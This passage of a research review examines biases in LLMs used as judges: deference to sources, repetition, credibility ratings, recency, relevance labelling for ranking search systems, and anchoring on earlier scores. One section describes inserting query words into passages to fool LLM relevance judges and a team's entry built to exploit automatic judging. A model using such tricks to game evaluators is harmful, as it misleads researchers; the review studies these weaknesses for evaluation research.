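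Even so, testing models only with wrong notes can't show which one uses sources best. A model that ignores every source will resist false claims but also fail to learn from true ones. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge this and recommend measuring both how well a model rejects false claims and how well it uses correct evidence. They did not test people.

They also examined the internal activity of the open-weight models to find out whether the two kinds of deference have the same cause. They identified one pattern associated with endorsement by a source and another with endorsement by a user, then removed each separately. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and with wrong users by 41.6.

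The two patterns were less separate in OLMo-3.1. Removing the user pattern left agreement with sources unchanged, but removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user pattern did. The two tendencies overlap, but a developer who reduces one can't assume the other is gone.

### Conflicting sources and repeated claims

An LLM judge often has to deal with sources that contradict each other. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or other entity. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured

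*preference = P(version A with sources) − P(version A without sources)*

They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any position bias.

All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. This looks like a reasonable use of evidence, because the tables were equally plausible and the models had no other basis for choosing between them. The agencies' names also suited the facts. For example, a person's details might be attributed to a civil registry, which is usually a reliable source for a date of birth.

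The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. An author's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects. Most models slightly preferred women, whereas earlier studies by other researchers had found that people give more credibility to men. Schuster and colleagues did not test people themselves.

Repetition overturned the preference for official sources. When two social media users each had a table with the same fact, every model preferred their version to the government's. This could be reasonable, since two independent witnesses can outweigh one, but showing a single user's table twice had almost the same effect. It moved the preference by an average of 30.0 percentage points, compared with 33.9 for two different users.

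The researchers also listed both users above a single copy of the table, which gave the models two witnesses but no repeated text. The preference moved by only 6.2 points, so the models were responding mostly to the repeated text and not to the second witness. This fails the test of proportion, because a source that repeats itself adds no new evidence.

People make a similar mistake, known as the illusory truth effect, in which reading a statement twice makes it seem more accurate. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which familiarity from repetition outweighed the credibility of the source. The resemblance supports the view that models share human biases, but a proper comparison would give people the same tables as the models.

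In a separate test, the researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answers showed a significant preference opposite to the one the model had shown when choosing between facts. A model's answers about credibility therefore don't reliably predict how it will treat information from those sources.

### Ratings of news outlets

Most studies of news credibility collect this kind of opinion. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, had Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate 27 American and 20 German outlets by name, without showing them any articles. They compared these ratings with expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and with public surveys. The table shows the rank correlations for the credibility of the American outlets. A negative value means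 the two rankings tend to run in opposite directions.

| Ratings by | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

For the German outlets, the correlation with experts was between 0.86 and 0.93, and agreement with the public was again weaker. If the experts are right, an outlet's name gives these models useful information about its credibility. But the models may have learned the experts' ratings from their training data. Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, another ratings site, appeared in 1.8 per cent of GPT-OSS's explanations and 0.04 per cent of Llama's. Recalling a published rating is a legitimate way to use a source's track record, but it makes the match with experts much weaker evidence of good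 judgment.

The models' ratings were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that this could be because the models agree with the experts, whose ratings were also closer to Democrats' views. They report that all three models' correlations with Democrats were statistically significant, as was Llama's negative correlation with Republicans. But with only 27 outlets, the size of the political difference is uncertain.

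Another difficulty is that the researchers asked the models about factual reporting when comparing them with experts, but about trustworthiness when comparing them with the public. The models must have ranked the outlets differently under the two wordings. Mixtral's correlation with the experts was 0.84, and the experts' correlation with Independents was 0.77. If Mixtral had given the same ranking both times, its correlation with Independents would have to be at least 0.30, but the published figure is 0.08. Some of the apparent distance between models and the public therefore comes from the change of question.

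The human ratings came from existing surveys about the same outlets, so people and models did not do an identical task. In 2025, Loru and colleagues had models and non-experts follow the same procedure for evaluating news sites. The models' ratings were similar to those of experts, but the words the models used to justify them suggested that they relied on different criteria than people did. Models and people can therefore reach similar ratings in different ways.

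In another 2025 study, Yang and Menczer assigned models partisan roles and found that their credibility ratings shifted in favour of outlets on the assigned side. They compared the models' ratings with experts' ratings but did not have people play the same roles. A model playing a role is following instructions, so the shift isn't an error in itself. But an outlet's record of accuracy doesn't change with the politics of the person rating it, so a developer who gives an LLM judge a political persona should expect worse credibility ratings.

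A source's political lean may also affect whether people see it. Dai, Cao and colleagues found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that models writing answers to search queries tended to cite left-leaning news sources more often. This difference does not by itself establish a bias, because left- and right-leaning outlets may also differ in accuracy or in how well they cover a topic.

### Newer dates

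A page's date can be good evidence of whether it is correct when the subject changes over time. For a query about current tax rates, a page from this year is more likely to be correct than one from 1980, but the date hardly matters for a query about the life cycle of a flea. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether invented dates affect rerankers, which are models that reorder a search engine's results. They used 129 queries from the 2021 and 2022 TREC Deep Learning tracks and seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B.

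Each model first ranked 100 passages without dates. The researchers then put a publication date at the start of every passage, from 1926 for the first-place passage to 2025 for the last, with each place dated one year later than the one above it. When the models ranked the passages again, the top ten became newer by an average of 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places. The larger models' rankings changed less.

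The average shifts are small for a list that covers a century. Reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer. The top ten also started with the ten oldest dates, so any change in which passages were there would look like a preference for new passages. Even random reshuffling would make the top of the list newer and the bottom older, the pattern Fang and colleagues found. Some reshuffling was likely even without dates, because the models ranked ten passages at a time and the second ranking started from a different order.

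A second experiment used pairs of passages that human assessors had given the same relevance grade. After a model chose one, the researchers dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025. The model then switched to the other passage up to 25 per cent of the time on average. This evidence is more direct, but the researchers never gave the preferred passage the newer date, so some of the switches may have come from adding any date at all.

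Fang and colleagues relied on existing human relevance labels and didn't show the dated passages to people. They also didn't separate queries for which a passage's age matters from other queries. A better experiment would assign dates at random, include a condition in which every passage has the same date, and check whether newer passages gain only on queries that call for recent information.

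## The view that imperfect labels still rank search systems correctly

Developers often collect relevance labels to find out which of two search systems is better, not to learn about any single passage. If a model grades every passage half a point too high, both systems' scores rise, and the better one should still rank higher. Random errors should mostly cancel out over many queries. On this view, a bias in the labels does harm only when it favours one system over another.

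The argument doesn't extend to a credibility rating that a reader sees beside a single article, because nothing averages out the error. For relevance labels, the argument depends on how researchers turn the labels into a ranking of systems.

### From labels to a ranking

The most common measure is nDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. For each query, researchers take the grades of the passages that a system returned, in order, and give each one less weight the further down the list it appears:

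*DCG = g₁ / log₂ 2 + g₂ / log₂ 3 + g₃ / log₂ 4 + …*

The first grade, *g₁*, counts in full, the second at 63 per cent and the third at 50 per cent. Dividing the total by the score of the best possible ordering of the judged passages gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. nDCG@10 uses only the first ten results. A system's overall score is its average over all queries.

To compare model labels with human labels, researchers score the same systems twice, once with each set, and check whether the two rankings agree. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau:

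*τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs*

A τ of 0.9 means that the two rankings disagree on 5 per cent of the pairs, and a τ of 0.5 means 25 per cent. By a convention from Ellen Voorhees, who researches search evaluation, two rankings are equivalent for practical purposes if their τ is at least 0.9 and noticeably different if it is below 0.8.

### An invented example

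Suppose systems A and B each return three passages for one query, with no passage in common. The correct grades are 2, 1 and 1 for A's passages and 1, 1 and 1 for B's. A is better because its first passage is better than B's and its other two are as good as B's.

Suppose one judge adds a point to every grade, while another reads each system's results in a separate prompt and takes a point off any passage that follows a good one. The second judge shows the contrast effect from the threshold priming experiments.

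| Labels | A's grades | B's grades | A's nDCG | B's nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| One point added to every grade | 3, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| One point off after a good passage | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The extra point adds the same amount to both systems' DCG, so it narrows the relative gap between them but can't change their order. The contrast effect reverses the order because A's excellent first result makes its other passages look worse, while B has no excellent passage and so its score doesn't drop.

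The reversal depends on how the judge groups the passages. If all six were in one prompt in random order, the good passage would be as likely to come before any one of B's passages as before either of A's other two. Over many queries, A would rank above B. Context effects therefore distort the ranking most when a passage's neighbours depend on which system found it.

Even a constant error can affect how systems compare. Because nDCG divides by a different ideal score for each query, adding a point to every grade changes how much each query counts in the average, which could reverse a close result. Suppose researchers instead count a passage as relevant if its grade is at least 2, and score each system by its share of relevant passages. A scores one third and B scores zero with the correct labels, but the extra point makes all six passages count as relevant, so the systems tie.

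### How well the rankings agree

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) tested Microsoft's in-house version of GPT-4 on a TREC collection from 2004. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across 32 prompts, kappa between the model and the TREC assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. For comparison, they calculated a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained human assessors in an older study.

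They then used labels from the prompt with the highest kappa to rank 110 runs, which are sets of results that research groups had submitted to TREC. Kendall's τ between the model's ranking and the human one was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the measure, and the top three runs were the same. This agreement is good but below the 0.94 that Voorhees found when comparing rankings from different human assessors on another collection. The model's labels were much less useful for finding the queries on which systems did badly, with a τ of only 0.42 to 0.44.

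GPT-4 might also have seen the 2004 labels in its training data. A later test at TREC 2024 largely removed that worry, because the organizers had made its queries public only a few weeks before the deadline. They produced labels with *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), an open-source version of the Bing method, using GPT-4o. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared these labels with those of NIST's assessors on 27 queries, for 77 runs from 19 teams.

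The two rankings had a τ of 0.89 when systems were scored by nDCG over the first 20 results, and 0.94 over the first 100. For single queries, the average τ over the first 20 results was 0.55. With nine randomly drawn queries, it was 0.77. The disagreements are large on individual queries and shrink as researchers average over more queries, as the practical case predicts.

UMBRELA also graded more leniently than the assessors. On average, the assessors graded 172 passages per query as irrelevant, while UMBRELA graded 108 from the same pool as irrelevant. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor graded 0. The system rankings still agreed, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for evaluating whole systems.

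### When the measure matters

The strongest evidence that biased labels can produce good rankings comes from *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, August 2026), a study of Brazilian legal documents. Four experts graded 812 pairs of queries and documents from 0 to 2, and their average grades served as reference labels. Three models then graded each pair twice, once giving only a score and once giving a reason first. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels and compared the rankings from the models' labels with the reference ranking.

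They used four measures: nDCG@10, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), precision at 10 (P@10) and recall at 10 (R@10). MRR depends only on how high the first relevant document appears. P@10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant, and R@10 is the share of all known relevant documents that appear in those ten. The table shows Kendall's tau for each measure.

| Labels from | nDCG@10 | MRR | P@10 | R@10 |
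|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, score only | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reason first | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-mini, score only | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-mini, reason first | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Sabiazinho-4, score only | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Sabiazinho-4, reason first | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Individual experts (range) | 0.54–0.94 | 0.77–0.92 | 0.67–0.90 | 0.16–0.92 |

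When giving only a score, GPT-5-mini overrated documents by an average of 0.47 points on a two-point scale, and DeepSeek overrated them by 0.08. But GPT-5-mini's labels produced the better ranking by both nDCG@10 and MRR, so a developer who chose the judge with the smaller average error would have ended up with a worse ranking.

Fernandes and colleagues recommend model labels for nDCG@10 and MRR but not for P@10 and R@10. They suggest that overrating made the P@10 and R@10 rankings less stable because it causes some irrelevant documents to be labeled relevant. That fits the tie in the invented example, but it can't be the whole explanation, because MRR also divides documents into relevant and irrelevant. The collection had only about 6.5 relevant documents per query, so a single changed label could change P@10 or R@10 a lot.

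The difference between the measures is also smaller than the recommendation suggests. Fifteen systems make 105 pairs, so a τ of 0.92 means that the two rankings order about four pairs differently, and a τ of 0.83 means about nine. Eight of the systems were versions of the same word-matching formula, BM25, and there were only 46 queries. The low figures for some experts also call for caution, because two of those experts left about 90 or 100 pairs unjudged.

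*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, an October 2026 follow-up by Fernandes and Pereira, supports the favourable half of the result. They tested Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers and doesn't generate text. On this collection and another of legislative proposals, Jev matched the reference grade exactly for only 55 and 65 per cent of pairs, but τ was between 0.90 and 0.93 for nDCG@10 and MRR. They did not retest P@10 or R@10.

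### Errors that favour some systems

The practical case depends on errors affecting all systems equally, and several known errors don't. Overrating is uneven, for example. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages from TREC 2019 and 2020. The models graded 45 to 67 per cent of passages higher than the human assessors did, and only 5 to 12 per cent lower. They often raised irrelevant passages to a 1 or a 2 but rarely to a 3, and a passage that already deserves a 3, the top grade, can't be overrated. This brings the grades of good and bad passages closer together, which reduces the measured advantage of a system that finds the good ones. Yu and colleagues did not test whether it changed the order of systems.

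Some overrating depends on whether a passage contains the words of the query. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Marwah Alaofi and colleagues inserted search queries somewhere in the middle of passages made of 100 random words. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26 per cent of these passages the top grade. They also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and the human assessors had judged irrelevant. These passages fooled most of the nine models tested more easily than the random words did.

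GPT-4o was the least affected by the inserted text. It gave every nonsense passage a 0, and when the whole query was inserted into real passages, its average error was 0.16 points, compared with 1.39 for Cohere's Command-R.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of a query's words separately from the effect of its meaning. For the query "do goldfish grow", one inserted sentence answered the question without using its words: "these orange cyprinids continue to increase in size". Another contained the words "goldfish" and "grow" but only described them as an example of word grouping. Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, gave similar grades in both cases, while Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 mostly gave a 0 when the sentence didn't answer the question. When the inserted sentence was the query itself, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages the top grade.

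A language model that overrates irrelevant passages because they contain the query's words could favour some search systems over others. BM25 finds passages by matching those words, so its mistakes are the kind of passage the model overrates. A system that searches by meaning makes different mistakes and would benefit less. Website owners could also exploit the error by filling pages with likely queries. Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that matching words influence people too, so human labels may already contain some of this bias.

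Another error favours newer systems. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that LLM judges have "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers". According to Yu and colleagues, the same research found no general preference for LLM-written text. The advantage seems to go to systems that choose passages the way the judge does.

Poor labels can be worse than no labels. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) used human labels for each system's top three results and had Llama 3.1 8B label the fourth through tenth. They then compared which differences between systems were statistically significant under these labels and under the full set of human labels. They scored the agreement, with 1 meaning the same conclusions and 0 meaning no better than chance.

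On the TREC 2019 collection, the score was 0.73 with the few human labels alone, and adding the model's labels lowered it to 0.61. The score also fell on the other two collections. Showing the model examples of relevant passages raised the 2019 score to 0.93. But on TREC-8, an older collection with longer documents, the best score with such examples was 0.73, below the 0.83 from human labels alone. This was a small model, so GPT-4o might have done better, but the result shows that adding a model's labels doesn't always improve a comparison of search systems.

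### Whether models should replace human judges

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a TREC collection. The resulting ranking of search systems had a τ of 0.86 with the ranking based on human labels. They still advised against giving up human judges, because models might have unknown biases and because researchers would be using language models to evaluate other language models. Soboroff, who also worked on the 2024 UMBRELA comparison, makes the second point more generally: "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A program that decides whether a document is relevant is already a search system, or at least part of one. Using it as the judge limits what researchers can measure, because a system that recognizes relevance better than the judge will lose points wherever they disagree.

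Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested this concern on the TREC 2024 data. They looked at the best systems because researchers usually want to know whether a new method beats those. Among the top 20, Kendall's tau between the rankings from UMBRELA's labels and from human labels was 0.51, compared with 0.89 for all the systems. The system that ranked first with UMBRELA's labels came fifth with the human labels.

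Some of this drop is inevitable, because the best systems have similar scores and, with only 27 queries, chance can easily change their order. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second set of human labels for these queries, so the data can't show whether two human judges would have agreed any better about the top 20. Even so, a τ of 0.89 is weak support for a claim that one leading system beats another.

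Clarke and Dietz's next example is harder to explain by chance. The WaterlooClarke team built an entry to exploit automatic judging. The team collected the top documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them mainly by the model's preferences and grades. The entry came 5th with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human labels.

They then simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's labels, then scored them with the same labels. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95, although they scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Among the top 20 systems, τ fell to 0.44. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs.

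Using exactly the same labels to build and to score a system is an extreme case. But search engines increasingly use language models to reorder results, so milder overlap is likely even when no one intends to cheat. The simulation also showed that reordering results by UMBRELA's labels consistently improved the systems' scores from human judges. Developers will therefore want to use the labels inside the systems that the labels are supposed to test.

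Clarke and Dietz conclude that only people can supply the standard, because search systems exist to serve people. Thomas and colleagues mostly agree about the standard but disagree about who should do most of the labelling. At Bing, they compared labels with ratings from the people who had made the searches. By that measure, GPT-4 was 28 per cent more accurate than typical crowd workers, while Microsoft employees were 24 per cent more accurate. A hired judge has to guess what someone else wanted, so a human label isn't necessarily right. Bing's approach still depends on collecting new ratings from searchers, and a research group that relies on UMBRELA alone has no such ratings to check its labels against.

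### Batches and the missing test

The practical case also supports batching, if the labels are nearly as accurate and cost far less. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets in each prompt. For six of the models, batches of up to 100 reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points and saved over 80 per cent of what a developer pays for the text going into and out of a model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost between 27 and 36 points in very large batches.

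Pipal and colleagues recommend batches of 25 to 100 and note that the added error is smaller than the disagreement between the human coders. But the recommendation may not apply to search results. Passages are longer than tweets, so the instructions take up less of each prompt and sharing them across a batch saves less. Some models also fail to return usable labels for a batch. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that with only ten items per prompt, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72 per cent of the items in one political science task.

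Accuracy is also the wrong test here, because batching can change many labels while barely changing accuracy. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, so they could not measure how many labels would change in a different order. They also had no search systems to rank. A ranking based on enough queries should still hold if the changed labels fall at random, but it might not if the changes depend on which system's passages share a prompt.

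Chen and colleagues left open whether threshold priming changes the ranking of systems. The comparisons that support the practical case don't test this, because the judges in them graded one document at a time. Faggioli and colleagues listed as an advantage that models can judge a document "without being affected by documents they have seen before", but this is true only if each document has its own prompt.

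The closest evidence comes from human labelers: anchoring made the labels of Eickhoff's crowd workers noticeably worse at ranking TREC systems. Biased labels can therefore change a ranking, at least when the bias is strong. To test whether threshold priming also changes rankings, researchers could have a model grade the same TREC pool three times: one passage per prompt, in random batches, and in batches that keep each system's results together. If labels made in batches still rank systems correctly, all three sets should put the systems in nearly the same order.

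## Whether irrelevant scores and wording change a judgment

A publisher's name can be evidence that an article is true, so it may be reasonable for a model to consider it. A random score is as likely to appear beside a good text as beside a bad one, so it should not affect the judgment. If a model follows the score anyway, reasonable use of evidence can't explain why.

Irrelevant numbers influence people's estimates. In the best-known experiment on anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it had stopped at 65. If models do the same, that supports the view that they share human biases. It would also limit how much batching can explain, because a prompt can contain an irrelevant number and only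 one text to judge.

### Random scores from an earlier round

Some automated systems send a text back for revision until a judge accepts it, and the record of earlier attempts may stay in the judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that record changes the next score.

The researchers set 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, and had GPT-5.2 write one "competent but not exceptional" answer to each. Eight other models scored these fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Each prompt contained a single text. One condition gave no history, and another included a note that the text was a revision. In the anchored condition, the note also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. The researchers kept this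 score below the pass mark because a text that has passed isn't normally resubmitted.

The experiment produced 185,271 usable scores. The intervals are based on variation between the 20 texts, not between repeated runs of a model. The table compares the anchored condition with the condition with no history. Its last column shows the percentage-point change in the share of scores at or above the pass mark.

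| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
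| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though the drop was tiny for Gemma and the largest Llama. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change, and the two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. Claude's scores dropped the most, but the size of the drop also varied the most from text to text. Acceptance depends on how many scores lie near the pass mark, so Gemma accepted noticeably fewer texts even though its average score hardly changed.

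The size of the drop also depended on the type of task. Averaged over the models, scores fell by 0.28 to 0.34 points for creative writing, factual answers and summaries, but by only 0.05 for code review.

Scores that start near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, but this limit isn't enough to explain the shift. In the 60 combinations of model and task where the average score without history was at least 3 and below 4.5, scores fell in 50, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227.

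### Whether the value of the score matters

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, a higher number led to a higher estimate. To test whether the earlier score had the same effect, Kapetanovic and colleagues ran one of the creative writing tasks on GPT-4.1 with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. A model assigns a probability to each possible digit before writing one, and the researchers recorded these probabilities when GPT-4.1 wrote its score.

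When the prompt contained no earlier score, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 0.926 and the digit 4 a probability of 0.074. Adding an earlier score raised the probability of a 4 to almost 1, and the increase was practically the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9.

This looks more like a penalty for having failed before than a pull towards a particular number. But the evidence is narrow, because these probabilities could miss a change from 4.2 to 4.6, which would not affect the first digit. In a separate run on a summarization task, the value of the earlier score clearly mattered, with each extra point raising GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weak version of the pattern on the creative writing task, and the two larger Llama models showed no material shift.

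The experiment has no high anchors either. If an earlier score of 5 raised the new score, that would suggest anchoring in the usual sense. If it had no effect, a penalty for failure would be the better explanation.

The anchored condition also added an attempt number and changed the layout, as well as supplying a score. On the creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full record, so almost a third of the drop appeared with the note alone. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would need a matching prompt with a number unrelated to quality.

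The experiment presented the random scores to the judges as genuine earlier evaluations, and a genuine failing grade is a reason to read a text more critically. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the judgments were not independent, which their results support. The experiment used one text per task and no human participants, so it can't show how large the effect would be on other material or whether people would do better.

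The scores moved towards the earlier verdict (assimilation), whereas good earlier texts have mostly lowered the scores of later ones (contrast). Yao and colleagues found the same difference with refund requests, where earlier decisions produced assimilation and earlier facts produced contrast.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted the messages into three categories. An older classifier, built on Llama 3 8B, had labeled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly.

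GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62 per cent of the 222 errors (48 messages) with no history and 22.97 per cent with a note that the message was under review again. When the prompt contained the classifier's wrong label, it corrected only 11.26 per cent (25 messages).

For the other 219 messages, the researchers invented an earlier label, choosing one of the two wrong categories at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.26 to 68.49 per cent. Of the 167 it had labeled correctly with no history, it changed 17 (10.18 per cent) to the invented label.

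There is a reasonable case for some of this deference. With no history, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages, and the old classifier was right on 219. Both were right on 167, only the classifier on 52, and only GPT-4.1 on 48. Since GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the classifier on these messages, giving weight to a genuine label from the classifier would have been reasonable. The invented labels were always wrong, but GPT-4.1 had no way to detect this.

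A developer who asks a second judge to look for errors wants information that the first verdict didn't contain. A judge that partly copies the first verdict provides less new information, so deference can defeat the purpose of the second check even when it is reasonable.

### Anchors in numerical estimates

Experiments on factual estimates come closer to the original research on people. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions with two kinds of anchor.

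For 60 of the questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number and then had to estimate it. One question asked how many fjords there are in Norway, with 2,500 as an anchor. The researchers ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

*anchoring index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|*

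An anchoring index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. In studies of people, the index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. Among the models, it ranged from 0.278 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.618 for Llama 3.2 1B, with GPT-4o at 0.340. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models were at least as anchored as people, but that majority was only six of 11, and the people in those studies answered different questions from the models.

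A comparison question can hint at the answer, since someone who asks whether there are more than 2,500 fjords has presumably picked a plausible number. The other 40 questions avoided this by opening with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before asking for the weight of a pelican. The researchers found a clear effect on 12.8 per cent of these questions for GPT-4o and 5.0 per cent for Qwen3-235B, compared with 36.7 and 33.3 per cent of the comparison questions. For the two smallest models, the irrelevant statement affected over 60 per cent.

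These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers tested each kind of anchor differently. With the irrelevant statements, they measured how much the answer changed but not whether it moved towards the number, so some of the changes may be a general disturbance rather than anchoring.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, includes the condition missing from the experiment on judges. Jhang gave newer models the same numbers under two descriptions, either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang used a ratio-based version of the anchoring index to measure how much the anchors shifted the models' answers under each description over 50 questions.

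When the prompt said that the number was random, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had only small average indices. The index for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was 0.039, so its estimates were typically about 3 per cent higher after the high anchor than after the low one. Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946, and its estimates more than doubled when the anchor did.

Qwen3-8B's result is the strongest evidence here of a model following a number it had no reason to follow. The other results are encouraging but harder to interpret, because a model that already knows an answer doesn't need an anchor. Jhang found during development that GPT-6.1 Sol knew many of the answers, and so dropped the formal anchoring tests for it. Similarly, in the reliable-source condition, a model that knows the answer is right to ignore a source that is wrong by half.

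The answer format also mattered. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.338, but gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.197.

Factual estimates also differ from quality scores because they have a true answer, which a model may remember. A better test for LLM judges would combine the two designs by showing a judge an earlier score and, in some prompts, stating that a random-number generator had produced it. A judge that used evidence sensibly would adjust its score only when the earlier score was genuine.

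### Where in the network the anchor acts

Huang and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, which processes text through 32 layers. They disrupted the model's processing of a question, restored the original activity for one word at one layer, and measured how much this brought back the original answer. A large recovery means that the word matters at that layer.

For questions with a comparison, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. Even there, they were not clearly more important than the words naming the question's subject. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and arises while the model is still combining words into larger units of meaning.

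The finding comes from ten questions and one small model. It is also unclear how specific it is to anchoring, since a model has to process any word before using it. A number used as legitimate evidence might leave a similar trace in the early layers. Comparing a random anchor with an informative one in the same model would be a better test.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six older open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. It calculated the probability of every answer from 0 to 100 per cent rather than collecting answers. High anchors usually raised the average of these distributions, by amounts that differed greatly between models. The study also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability by removing parts of the prompt in every combination. A larger shift in the estimate did not always come with a larger contribution from the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo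 therefore makes no claim about the internal mechanism, or about whether it resembles the human one.

### Positive and negative questions

A framing effect is easiest to detect when two wordings have a fixed logical relation. For example, a judge asked whether an answer is truthful, and then whether it is not truthful, should say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Giving the same reply to both is a contradiction whether or not the answer is truthful. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses opposite wordings for this reason in its tests on moral dilemmas.

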